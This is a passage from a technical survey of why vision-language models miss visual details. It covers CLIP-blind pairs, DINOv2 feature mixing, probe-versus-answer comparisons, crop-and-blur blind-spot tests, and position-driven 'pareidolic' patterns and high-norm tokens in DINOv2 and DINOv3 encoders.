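Tong and colleagues' own fix, which they call a mixture of features, adds DINOv2 to a vision-language model. In the simplest version, they replaced each CLIP feature in the original LLaVA with a weighted sum of CLIP and DINOv2 features. With 75% DINOv2, the score on MMVP rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. DINOv2 alone did worse than this mixture on both tests, at 13.4% and 68.5. All of these MMVP scores are below chance, so part of the gain may only mean that the model repeated its answers less often.

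A second version gives the language model both sets of features, alternating between them. In LLaVA-1.5, this raised the MMVP score from 24.7% to 31.3%, or ten more pairs answered correctly. It also doubled the number of image features from 576 to 1,152. Accuracy at reading text in images dropped from 61.3% to 58.7%, and the score on MMBench, a general test, dropped from 67.7% to 65.4%.

MMVP favours DINOv2, because it includes only pairs that DINOv2 separates. Tong and colleagues' results with a masked autoencoder help check for this bias, because that model played no part in choosing the pairs. At a lower image resolution, adding the masked autoencoder gave 27.3% and adding DINOv2 gave 28.0%, a difference of one pair. The gain does not seem to depend on the choice of pairs, though it is only four or five pairs in either case.

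Li and colleagues achieved the same 31.3% without changing the encoder, using a decoding method that calculates the language model's next-word probabilities with and without the image, then gives extra weight to the difference. They also list 31.3% for DIVA, a method that retrains CLIP's image encoder with feedback from an image generator. The score is a poor guide to where the fault lay, since three such different repairs work equally well.

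The largest change in Tong and colleagues' results was between the original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, which both used CLIP. At the same image resolution, the original scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. The newer version had a newer language model and different training data. Neither score is better than guessing, but the difference is another sign that CLIP was not the only source of the errors.

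### Retraining CLIP's image encoder

Running two encoders is expensive, so Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, transferred some of DINOv2's structure into CLIP. Copying DINOv2's embeddings outright would break the match with CLIP's text encoder. Instead, they trained CLIP's image encoder to reproduce DINOv2's judgements of how similar two images are:

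$$\min_f\ w\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(k_1(f(x),f(x'))-k_2(g(x),g(x'))\big)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here f is the encoder in training, f₀ the original CLIP encoder and g DINOv2. The functions k₁ and k₂ measure similarity, x and x′ are two images, and w balances the two terms. The first term pushes apart images that DINOv2 separates, and the second keeps each embedding near its original position so that images still match their captions.

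| Task (larger CLIP model) | Caption matching, before and after | Linear probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 57.0% → 59.6% | 65.2% → 69.4% |
| Traffic signs | 50.6% → 52.5% | 72.9% → 74.5% |
| Distance in artificial scenes | 20.2% → 23.4% | 23.0% → 30.8% |
| Counting in artificial scenes | 19.4% → 21.1% | 41.3% → 49.7% |

Caption matching improved by about 2 to 3 points, and image search with captions improved slightly. A smaller CLIP model gained almost nothing on distance and counting, and lost 3.9 points on house numbers. On counting, the linear probe was already twice as accurate as caption matching before retraining, and it gained five times as much. Retraining therefore makes counts easier to recover from the embeddings, but caption matching still recovers them poorly. The method also copies DINOv2's similarities where they are wrong, so it can give similar embeddings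 to images that CLIP had distinguished.

In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a similar use of DINOv2 with more caption matching. Post-training means briefly training a finished model on a smaller dataset. Earlier researchers had avoided the contrastive loss at this stage because it made CLIP forget what it had learned, and they blamed small batches. Wang and colleagues trace most of the problem to the temperature τ. If a non-match is already less similar than the true match by a margin Δ, its influence on training is at most

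$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

For a margin of 0.1, this limit is 3.4 at τ = 0.07 and 0.0045 at τ = 0.01, so training at the lower temperature has almost no effect on well-separated pairs. Average accuracy on 12 image-classification datasets was 61.8% initially, 57.9% after training at τ = 0.07, and 62.9% after training at τ = 0.01.

On MMVP, their full method scored 24.2%, compared with 19.0% for an earlier post-training method, averaged over three runs. The gain amounts to seven or eight more correct pairs, and the score is still no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues say that methods that use an image generator during training, such as DIVA, do best on fine detail but need much more computing power.

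Improving CLIP does not necessarily improve a model built on it. Wang and colleagues put their encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest and found no net change across eight benchmarks, though Gong and colleagues report gains from a similar swap. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) suggests that the benefit comes partly from faster early learning. In that study, a LLaVA model learned to answer chart questions faster with an encoder trained on deliberately confusing captions, but its lead over a model with ordinary CLIP shrank as both trained on more examples. Both models also kept improving on charts that the retrained encoder had matched to the wrong caption.

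## Visual details that the encoder holds and the language model does not use

A better image encoder helps a vision-language model only if the language model uses what the encoder supplies. Researchers have compared probes on the encoder with the whole model's answers in many real systems, and on most tasks they found information in the encoder that the language model did not use. The evidence is least clear for object positions.

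### Comparing a probe with the model's answer

If a model misreads arrows on road signs, researchers can train a linear probe on the encoder's output to predict the arrow's direction, then compare the probe's accuracy on new photographs with the whole model's. If the probe gets 95% right and the model gets 55%, the encoder's output distinguishes the arrows, and the problem lies somewhere after the encoder.

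Such a probe has an advantage over the model because it was trained on this exact question with labelled answers. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) therefore also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. If those probes had also scored well, probe accuracy would have reflected the ability to fit labels more than the contents of the representation.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that differences in probe accuracy between layers do not measure how much information is lost. A later layer may hold the same information in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read.

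When the probe and the model both fail, the result shows little, because the probe may be too weak to detect the detail. If the probe fails but the model answers correctly, and not by guessing, the probe has failed to detect information that was there.

### Matching points across images

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the probe's advantage by using readouts that need no training. In one task, a dot marks a point on an object in one photograph, such as an animal's left leg, and four lettered dots mark points in a second photograph. The readout picks the lettered dot whose patch feature has the highest cosine similarity to the feature at the first dot. The vision-language model gets the same two photographs and has to name the matching letter. Only the depth task, judging which of two objects is closer to the camera, needed a trained readout.

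They connected four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, and left the encoders' weights unchanged. The table gives the results for two of the encoders.

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2, readout | DINOv2, model's answer | CLIP, readout | CLIP, model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in a new light or view | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% |
| Same part of a similar object | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
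| Part with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 17.1% |
| Closer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 53.8% |
| Odd object out | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% |

The readout scored higher than the model's answer in every case. Fu and colleagues also replaced the photographs with blank images, and the scores often barely changed. On the depth task, the model with CLIP scored 62.3% with the photographs and 61.8% with blank images. The models seem to have relied heavily on a preference for certain answer letters, which can also push a score below chance if those letters are seldom correct.

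The readouts did not always succeed. SigLIP, another encoder trained on captions, scored 24.8% at matching parts by function, so this test provides no evidence that its features carry that information.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurs. Readouts from the layers after the encoder stayed about as accurate through most of the language model, with some sharp drops in the last layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt, tuned on 1,000 examples, helped only a little. They then trained either the encoder, the language model or the projector (the small network between them) on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks. On the task in the table's first row, almost half of the original model's answers would have needed a different letter to match the overall distribution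 of correct letters. Training the language model reduced this share to 12%.

This is strong evidence that these models leave visual information unused, though the failures may partly reflect difficulty comparing images, since five of the six tasks involve more than one. The finding also complicates the case for adding DINOv2 to a vision-language model, which was Tong and colleagues' remedy for CLIP-blind pairs. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks but never produced the best vision-language model.

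### Dog breeds, counting and position

Chandhok and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks with a single image. They trained linear probes at three stages of each model and compared the probes' results with the model's written answers. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5.

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe after projector | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
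| Everyday objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The gap is by far the largest for breeds and species. Vocabulary may explain part of it, because the probe learned from labelled photographs which features belong to which breed, while LLaVA-1.5 had to rely on its earlier training. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the data used to train LLaVA-1.5 to answer questions concerned dog breeds.

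The probes' extra training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears in a comparison without probes. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested vision-language models and their own CLIP encoders on the same multiple-choice questions about fine-grained categories. The encoders, which choose by matching the image to each option's text, did substantially better than the full models.

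A larger language model narrowed the gap. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, had 31.0% accuracy on dog breeds with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion. The probe on the encoder stayed at about 90% accuracy.

On spatial questions, such as whether one object is above or to the left of another, the written answers were, by contrast, correct more often than the probes on the encoder and projector, which did badly. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that spatial tasks need better encoders. But their probes used the average of all the patch features, and averaging can erase information about where in the image each feature came from. The language model received the patches separately. Unless its better answers were guesses, the encoder's output contained spatial information that the probes missed.

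Other spatial properties survive averaging. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) describes probing the vision modules of four vision-language models for the slant of a textured surface. In the model examined most closely, the raw image patches contained almost no information about slant (an R² of 0.031), and the encoder built it up over its layers. The results are consistent with a bottleneck where the language model takes over.

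### What the language model stores about an image

Information can also reach the language model and go unused. At each layer, a language model stores two lists of numbers for every image patch, a key and a value. When it processes a word of the question, it uses the keys to set each patch's weight, then takes a weighted sum of the values. The image normally comes before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the stored values hold only visual information and the question cannot affect them.

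Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, tested these values in LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family. On six tasks, such as outlining objects and matching points between photographs, the best values outperformed the features that entered the language model. In point matching, the best values scored 46.1%, compared with 36.9% for the incoming features. The scores for the values are somewhat optimistic because Liu and colleagues picked the best result from all the layers.

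They then compared the values with the model's answers, question by question.

| | Matching points | Art style | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model got wrong | 64.0% | 46.2% | 20.7% |
| Questions the model got wrong but the values got right | 7.5% | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| Share of wrong answers that the values got right | 12% | 72% | 89% |
| Share expected from guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |

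Liu and colleagues emphasise the 33.3% for art style. However, each question has two options, so random guessing would also correctly answer half of the questions the model got wrong, or 23.1% of all questions. The values did better than guessing on art style and visual similarity, so the model did leave information unused on those tasks. On matching points, the values did worse than guessing on the questions the model got wrong, so unused information that this readout can find does not explain most of those errors.

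The study also found a loss before the language model. LLaVA-OneVision's training adjusted its SigLIP encoder, and the features that reached the language model did worse on all six tasks than the original SigLIP's features. Liu and colleagues measured the adjusted features after the projector, so the loss may have occurred in the encoder or the projector.

Some unused information can be recovered without retraining. Liu and colleagues found image keys in the last ten layers that hardly changed between pictures. When they blocked attention from the text to these keys, the score on POPE, a test for hallucinated objects, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method that uses the model's own attention to find and highlight the relevant part of the image. This improved accuracy in four families of models.

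### Shapes and faces without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model ignores some of the visual details it receives because it compares things by naming them. When comparing two pictures of a bicycle, the model can look for a "pedal" in each because that part has a common name. The joint where two tubes of the frame meet has no everyday name, so the model has to compare its appearance directly.

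They tested this with the four-dot task, dividing the points into those with well-known names and those without. They also made two artificial versions of the task. One used either common shapes, such as stars and circles, or randomly generated squiggles. The other used new images of either celebrities the model could recognise or people who do not exist. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would score 25%. The readout compares features inside the language model, at whichever layer works best.

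| What the model had to match | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Parts without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Known faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The gap is clearest for squiggles, where the readout matched 86.1% of the shapes, 29 percentage points more than the language model's best answers. Reasoning in words made the model's answers worse, apparently because it invented descriptions that did not fit the shapes.

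The faces are weaker evidence. The model and the readout both did worse on unknown faces, and the gap between them was nearly the same for unknown faces (8.4 points) as for known ones (7.6). In this model, the features themselves seem to distinguish unknown faces less well. The two gaps differed more clearly in smaller versions of Qwen3-VL.

Shahgir and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal features into the words they most resemble. In Gemma 3 12B, features from a picture of a star gave unrelated words until about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star". A feature from a squiggle gave "legs". This fits the idea that the model matches images to words where it can, but does not show that those words improve its answers.

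To test that, they trained two smaller models on arbitrary names for the squiggles. Each training example was a single picture with at most two shapes, so the training never involved matching shapes between pictures.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random six-character names | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Names of ordinary objects | 86.0% | 50.5% |
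| Matching squiggles, tested on new ones | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Every set of names helped. In their written reasoning, the models used the names to match shapes. For example, a model would note that the reference shape and option D were both a "brick", then choose D. Some of the gain may come from greater familiarity with the squiggles, which the untrained models had never seen. Ordinary names worked best for Qwen and random ones for Gemma, a difference that is hard to explain.

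Names were not necessary. Shahgir and colleagues trained the same two models to match squiggles directly, using 1,000 pairs of pictures. This training worked better than any set of names and also improved accuracy on mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. Qwen's accuracy rose from 36.8% to 99.0% on the simplest mazes and from 24.0% to 62.8% on the most complex. It also rose by 16 points on faces and 10.7 on parts of objects. Names learned for squiggles would not help with mazes, so the models had probably learned to compare shapes by appearance. A modest amount of training on the right task may be enough to fix this kind of failure.

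### Cropping and blurring parts of an image

Probes require labelled images or a task with known answers. *Perception Before Supervision* (Venkatraman, Thawakar and colleagues, 2026) looks for unused details with only unlabelled photographs and the model itself.

Given a photograph of a street, the model might write the question "What number is on the blue door?" and then a short answer, which stays fixed for the rest of the test. A program collects regions where the evidence might be. These are a box that the model proposes and the squares of a 3 × 3 and a 2 × 2 grid, as long as they cover between 1% and 50% of the image. For each region, the program runs the model on three versions of the photograph:

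- the full photograph
- a crop of the region with a 20% margin, enlarged to the original size
- the full photograph with the region blurred

Each run gives a probability for every possible next word at each point in the answer. The program measures how much two sets of probabilities, p and q, differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k=\tfrac12(p_k+q_k)$$

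This measure is 0 when the two sets are identical and at most ln 2 (about 0.69). A region counts as a blind spot if the crop changes the probabilities by at least a set amount, blurring changes them by no more than a separate limit, and the crop makes the model more certain of the first word.

Suppose the model gives "17" and "11" a probability of 50% each for the full photograph. The probability of "17" rises to 95% with the crop and to 52% with the door blurred. The divergence from the full photograph is 0.14 for the crop and 0.0002 for the blurred version. The entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 0.69 to 0.20 with the crop. The door is a blind spot if 0.14 is above the first threshold and 0.0002 is below the second. If blurring the door had changed the answer a lot, that would mean the model was already using it.

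Venkatraman and colleagues tried the test on 6,791 regions from 500 photographs. Across all regions, cropping and blurring changed the probabilities by similar amounts on average (0.359 and 0.387), and cropping made the model less certain. Among regions that passed, the average change was 0.265 for cropping and 0.016 for blurring, and cropping made the model more certain. This difference is largely a result of the selection, because the test chooses regions using these same three measurements.

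A more serious limitation is that the test can't always distinguish information the encoder missed from information the language model didn't use. Enlarging the door gives the encoder many more patches for the same digits. If the digits were too small for the encoder to resolve in the full photograph, the crop would still make the model more confident in its answer, and blurring would still change almost nothing. Ruling this out requires a probe on the patch features of the full photograph. The test also doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a region can pass when the crop makes the model more confident of a wrong number.

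The blind spots proved useful for training. Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, when given the full photograph, to match the probabilities for the crop and move away from those for the blurred version. Its score rose by 3.60 points on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and by 3.38 points on a test of fine-grained perception. Its score did not fall on any of the twelve benchmarks.

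### Spatial failures that may begin in the encoder

In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the problem to the encoder. They argue that CLIP-style training favours the overall meaning of an image over its layout, and that models lose more of the layout when they flatten the grid of patches into a single sequence. To test this, they built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with other encoders and with 2D-RoPE, a method that marks each patch with its row and column.

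Changing the encoder had a large effect on counting. Accuracy on CountBenchQA was 46.8% with CLIP and 73.9% with AIMv2, an encoder trained to generate image patches as well as text. On a test of spatial relations, CLIP scored 55.8% and AIMv2 with 2D-RoPE scored 60.3%.

On the two-dimensional tasks in CV-Bench, however, which include counting and spatial relations, the ordinary CLIP version scored 49.0% and beat all seven alternatives. Adding 2D-RoPE to CLIP also lowered its score on CountBenchQA to 29.0%. These mixed results give little support to the idea that flattening the patches is the main problem.

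The improvement in counting is better evidence that the encoder matters, but it does not prove that CLIP's output lacked the counts, because AIMv2's features may just be easier for a language model to read. Alam and colleagues did not use probes to check. In Chandhok and colleagues' tests, a probe on CLIP's features counted up to four objects with 93.5% accuracy. CLIP does not always lose position either, since LLaVA-1.5 could tell left from right almost perfectly in the What'sUp photographs.

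Fu and colleagues acknowledge that encoders have weaknesses. People are still better than vision models at judging three-dimensional shape. Fu and colleagues also found that InternVL, another vision-language model, could not make up for an encoder whose features did badly on a task.

### Where current models stand

Most of the models in these experiments are small or a few years old, but the strongest current models still fail at visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about images. It includes only questions that three people answered correctly and that a model could not answer from the text alone. A model gets credit for a question if at least one of its three attempts is correct.

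GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had the highest score at 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. The lowest score was 24.0%. Astra did well at recognising shapes (89.9%) and tracing lines (84.0%), but less well on relative orientation (56.5%). Counting was the hardest skill for the group as a whole, with scores ranging from 4.6% to Astra's 27.5%. When one question asked for the number of rings of a particular colour, Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts, and the correct answer was 106.

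Before Su and colleagues added Astra to the comparison, all eight models had failed 461 questions (16.0%) in all three attempts. They had failed 61.8% of the counting questions this way. Astra may have since solved some of the 461.

The scores do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use. Su and colleagues left out questions that current models already answered reliably, which lowers the scores, though allowing three attempts raises them. The human annotators could also zoom in on the original images, while some models received resized versions.

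It is also unclear from the scores whether the encoder or the language model caused an error. In one image, a comic-style speech bubble contained the made-up word "cirto". Astra and three other models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all 12 attempts. The encoder may have blurred the letters together, or the language model may have replaced an odd word with a likely one. A probe on the encoder could help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders cannot train one on Astra because OpenAI does not release its internal features. Cropping the bubble would test whether Astra can read the word when it is larger, but a correct reading would be consistent with both explanations. Three of the eight models have public weights, so researchers could probe those on the questions they missed.

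## Patterns that DINOv2 and DINOv3 produce from white noise

Some programs find objects without a language model, by comparing an encoder's patch features. These programs do badly with DINOv2 and DINOv3, although the features contain the information needed to find the objects. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) trace this failure to patterns in the patch features that appear even when the image is random noise.

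They studied unsupervised object discovery, in which a program draws a box around an object without any training on labelled boxes. Their main method, TokenCut, links image patches with similar features and divides the patches into two groups, one of which should be the object. A box is correct if it overlaps well enough with a labelled one. On VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs, TokenCut was right for 68.7% of images with DINO-B, the larger of the two original DINO encoders they tested, but for only 47.7% with DINOv2-B and 42.5% with DINOv3-B. Yet when researchers train a classifier on the encoders' patch features, the newer encoders do better on tasks such as outlining objects.

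### The white-noise test

In a white-noise image, each pixel's colour is random and unrelated to its neighbours'. Lin and colleagues fed each encoder one such image of 448 × 448 pixels, which DINOv3-B divides into a 28 × 28 grid of patches. For each patch, the researchers took the key from the last layer, a list of 768 numbers that the network uses to compare patches. They subtracted the average key and used a singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions along which the keys vary, ordered from most variation to least.

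Each direction gives every patch a score, c, which measures how far the patch's key lies along that direction. Putting the scores back on the grid makes a map. Because the pixels are random and the patches don't overlap, any smooth pattern in this map must come from the encoder. Lin and colleagues tested for such patterns with Moran's I, which compares neighbouring patches:

$$I = \frac{\text{average of } c_a c_b \text{ over neighbouring patches } a, b}{\text{average of } c_a^2 \text{ over all patches } a}$$

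If the scores are +1 on the left half of the grid and −1 on the right half, almost all neighbours agree and I is 0.96. If the scores are scattered at random, I is close to 0. A direction passed the test if I was above about 0.1. Lin and colleagues tested the directions from strongest to weakest and kept those before the first failure, which gave 62 directions in DINOv2-B and 13 in DINOv3-B.

The paper calls these directions pareidolic, after pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces and other patterns in random shapes. The strongest ones form smooth waves across the image in DINOv3-B, but only faint gradients in DINO-B.

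The patterns hardly depend on the particular noise. Across eight noise images, about 96% of the variation in DINOv3-B's keys recurred from image to image, compared with 75% for DINOv2-B and 20% for DINO-B. Random images share only their patch positions, so the recurring part must depend on a patch's position, not its content.

The same directions dominate the features of ordinary photographs. In DINOv2-B, 8% of the directions account for 53% of the variance, and in DINOv3-B, 2% account for 65%. The remaining directions still vary and carry information about the image, so this differs from dimensional collapse.

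### Why the patterns hide objects

Suppose each patch feature has two numbers. The first is +1 for a dog and −1 for grass, and the second encodes position, with +2 on the left of the image and −2 on the right. The position number accounts for 80% of the variance. A dog patch on the left is (1, 2), a dog patch on the right is (1, −2) and a grass patch on the left is (−1, 2). The two dog patches have a cosine similarity of −0.6, while the dog and grass patches on the left have a similarity of 0.6. A program that groups similar patches will therefore separate left from right instead of dog from grass.

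Multiplying the position number by ¼ reverses the result. The similarity is now 0.6 between the two dog patches and −0.6 between the dog and grass patches. A linear classifier trained to recognise dogs would not need this correction, since it can learn to ignore the position number. This is why the encoders can do well with trained classifiers and badly with TokenCut.

In 34% to 58% of the real photographs in VOC07, TokenCut with the DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders missed the object and drew a box that ran along two edges of the image and covered at least 40% of it. It drew the same box on all 50 white-noise images with DINOv3-B and on 46 of them with DINOv2-B.

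To test whether the patterns could cause the failure by themselves, Lin and colleagues added DINOv3-B's noise pattern to DINO-B's keys. As the pattern's share of the variance approached its share in DINOv3-B, object discovery fell to DINOv3-B's level. Shuffling the pattern's values among the patches lowered object discovery just as much, so the harm doesn't depend on the smooth shape that reveals the pattern in the noise test. Any signal that is unrelated to the objects and takes up this much of the variance could have the same effect.

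### Scaling the patterns down

Lin and colleagues' repair, Pareidolic Subspace Calibration, needs no training or labels. It multiplies a key's coordinate along each pareidolic direction j by

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{\frac{\text{median variance of the other directions}}{\lambda_j}}$$

where λⱼ is the variance along direction j, and all the variances come from the noise image. If a pareidolic direction has 100 times the median variance, the method multiplies that coordinate by 0.1. The multipliers stay the same for every photograph. For video, Lin and colleagues measured how well the selected region overlapped with the moving object in the DAVIS-2016 collection.

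| Encoder | VOC07, before and after | Video overlap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 40.7% → 63.4% | 23.7% → 69.6% |
| DINOv2-B | 47.7% → 65.4% | 43.7% → 71.1% |
| DINOv2-L | 46.4% → 65.5% | 51.8% → 72.1% |
| DINOv3-S | 39.6% → 65.4% | 15.6% → 71.4% |
| DINOv3-B | 42.5% → 68.1% | 22.9% → 77.0% |
| DINOv3-L | 39.9% → 63.2% | 18.6% → 78.5% |
| DINO-B, uncalibrated | 68.7% | 77.6% |

The calibration brings the newer encoders close to DINO-B. Since rescaling cannot add information, the encoders' outputs already contained the information that TokenCut needed, but TokenCut was not using it. A linear classifier trained to label every pixel in the ADE20K photographs scored 51.7 with DINOv3-B, with or without the calibration.

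The result depends on which directions are scaled down. Scaling down the same number of random directions gave 39.9% for DINOv2-B and 42.6% for DINOv3-B, no better than before. Removing the directions with the most variance in ordinary photographs lowered DINOv2-B's score to 30.1% but raised DINOv3-B's to 59.1%. Some of these high-variance directions presumably describe the objects, and choosing directions from a noise image helps to avoid them.

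DINOv3 doesn't always do worse than DINO at object discovery. Siméoni and colleagues also used TokenCut on VOC07, and their 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 scored 66.1%, compared with 60.1% for DINO-B. They used the encoder's final output and searched for the best similarity threshold for each encoder. Lin and colleagues instead used the keys, which had originally worked best for DINO. When they tried the final output, calibration helped less than it did with the keys, raising DINOv3-B from 47.5% to 57.8% and DINOv2-S from 51.7% to 53.5%. The size of the problem therefore depends on which features a program uses and how it compares them.

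With DINOv3, using only some of the keys may be enough. The last layer of DINOv3-B computes its keys in 12 groups, called heads, and the patterns are much stronger in five of them. Using only the head with the weakest patterns gave 71.5% on held-out photographs, compared with 67.8% for all 12 heads after calibration. This does not work in DINOv2 because the patterns affect every head.

### Earlier evidence of position in the features

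Other groups have not yet replicated the object-discovery results, but the patterns have some independent support. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) had already used a noise image to find similar directions in DINOv3. They noticed that patches on the left of one photograph tended to match patches on the left of another, even when the photographs showed unrelated things. Removing the directions improved the matching of corresponding points between images by up to 6.6 percentage points. *DINO-KNN* (2026), a method for outlining objects from a few examples, uses the same correction.

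Cuttano and colleagues interpret the directions as information about position, while Lin and colleagues compare them to expectations about what an image contains. The noise test fits the first, simpler interpretation at least as well, because the recurring part of the response can only depend on position. But removing the directions that best linearly predict a patch's row and column raised DINOv2-B's score on VOC07 only to 49.6%. If the patterns encode position, they do so in a more complicated way than as two coordinates.

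The two groups also disagree about when to correct the features. Cuttano and colleagues used corrected features for matching between photographs but the original features for grouping patches within one photograph, where they consider spatial information helpful. Their grouping method starts with small regions and merges similar ones. Since neighbouring patches often belong to the same object, position may help there, even though it causes errors in a method that splits the whole image in two.

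### The role of the patch-level loss

Lin and colleagues attribute these patterns to the masked-patch loss that DINOv2 and DINOv3 add to DINO's whole-image loss. To match the teacher's output at a masked patch, the student has to rely on the patch's position and surroundings. The masked-patch loss comes from iBOT, an earlier method that is otherwise similar to DINO.

The patterns were strong in the middle layers of every model family traced, and the families differed near the last layer. In DINO's last layer, the share of the response to noise that recurred fell to 22%, while in iBOT's it stayed at 68%. Across 24 public encoders, this share was 8% to 24% for those trained only with a whole-image loss and 48% to 96% for those trained with a patch-level loss. These encoders also differed in size, data and other training choices.

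Lin and colleagues therefore trained two small encoders on the same data from 100 ImageNet categories, in the same order and on the same schedule, but used the patch-level loss for only one. That encoder developed strong patterns within 10 epochs, and its final score on object discovery was 5.6 points lower than the other's, but it was better at classifying whole images by their nearest neighbours (69.7%, against 66.3%).

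They also continued training a finished iBOT encoder with and without the patch-level loss. Removing the loss weakened the patterns, and the encoder that kept it ended 8.4 points lower on object discovery. This is good evidence that the loss sustains the patterns, especially since the effect appears both when adding the loss and when removing it. However, each comparison used one pair of small encoders, and removing the loss also removed the masking of the student's input, so the masking itself could contribute.

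Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained encoders of four sizes with and without this patch-level loss. They tested how well patch similarities could track objects through a video, but did not use noise images. The loss made tracking worse in the two smaller sizes and slightly better in the two larger ones. It also improved classification and the outlining of objects at every size. Removing it would therefore make encoders worse at both tasks, so calibrating the finished encoder looks like the better option for most purposes.

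### High-norm tokens and registers

Large DINOv2 encoders have another defect, which affects a few patches in each image instead of a few directions in every patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of patch features had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These high-norm features tended to appear in plain background areas, such as a clear sky. They formed only in the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes tested, and only after a third of the training.

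Linear probes showed that these features had lost much of their information about the patch itself. A probe could identify a normal patch's position 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm patch's only 22.8%. High-norm patches were also worse for reconstructing the original pixels. But one high-norm patch was enough to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal patch. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network uses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

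The remedy is to add a few registers, extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image, where the network can store this information instead. The network discards them after the last layer. Four registers increase the computation by less than 2%. In DINOv2, adding registers removed the high-norm patches. The accuracy of LOST, another object-discovery method, on VOC07 rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

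Registers normally require training a new encoder. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by changing the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) is a partial replication that confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model. It also found high-norm tokens in some smaller encoders trained with labels or captions, so model size alone does not explain these tokens. In a DINOv2 model one size down, some patches received unusually high attention without having unusually high norms. Registers improved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The reason networks develop high-norm tokens is still unknown.

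Some results did not carry over to networks that process images at several resolutions. In PVT, one such network, the probe identified the position of every high-norm patch correctly, the opposite of the result for DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the 2% with the largest norms in each model, so every model has some, even if their norms are not unusually large.

Registers do not remove the patterns seen in the white-noise test. In DINOv2 encoders with registers, 48% to 58% of the response to noise still recurred. With TokenCut on VOC07, registers raised DINOv2-B's score only from 47.7% to 49.0%, but raised DINOv2-L's from 46.4% to 58.9%. The larger gain is consistent with Darcet and colleagues' finding of high-norm tokens in DINOv2-L but not in DINOv2-B. DINOv3 has the strongest noise patterns of all, even though it includes registers.

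### Gram anchoring and long training

Patch features can also get worse if training continues for too long. While training DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues saw ImageNet accuracy keep rising, but pixel-labelling accuracy began to fall after about 200,000 steps. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it eventually dropped below its early level. Patch features became similar to those of unrelated parts of the image and drifted towards the feature for the whole image. High-norm tokens were not the cause, because the model had registers and its patch features kept normal lengths.

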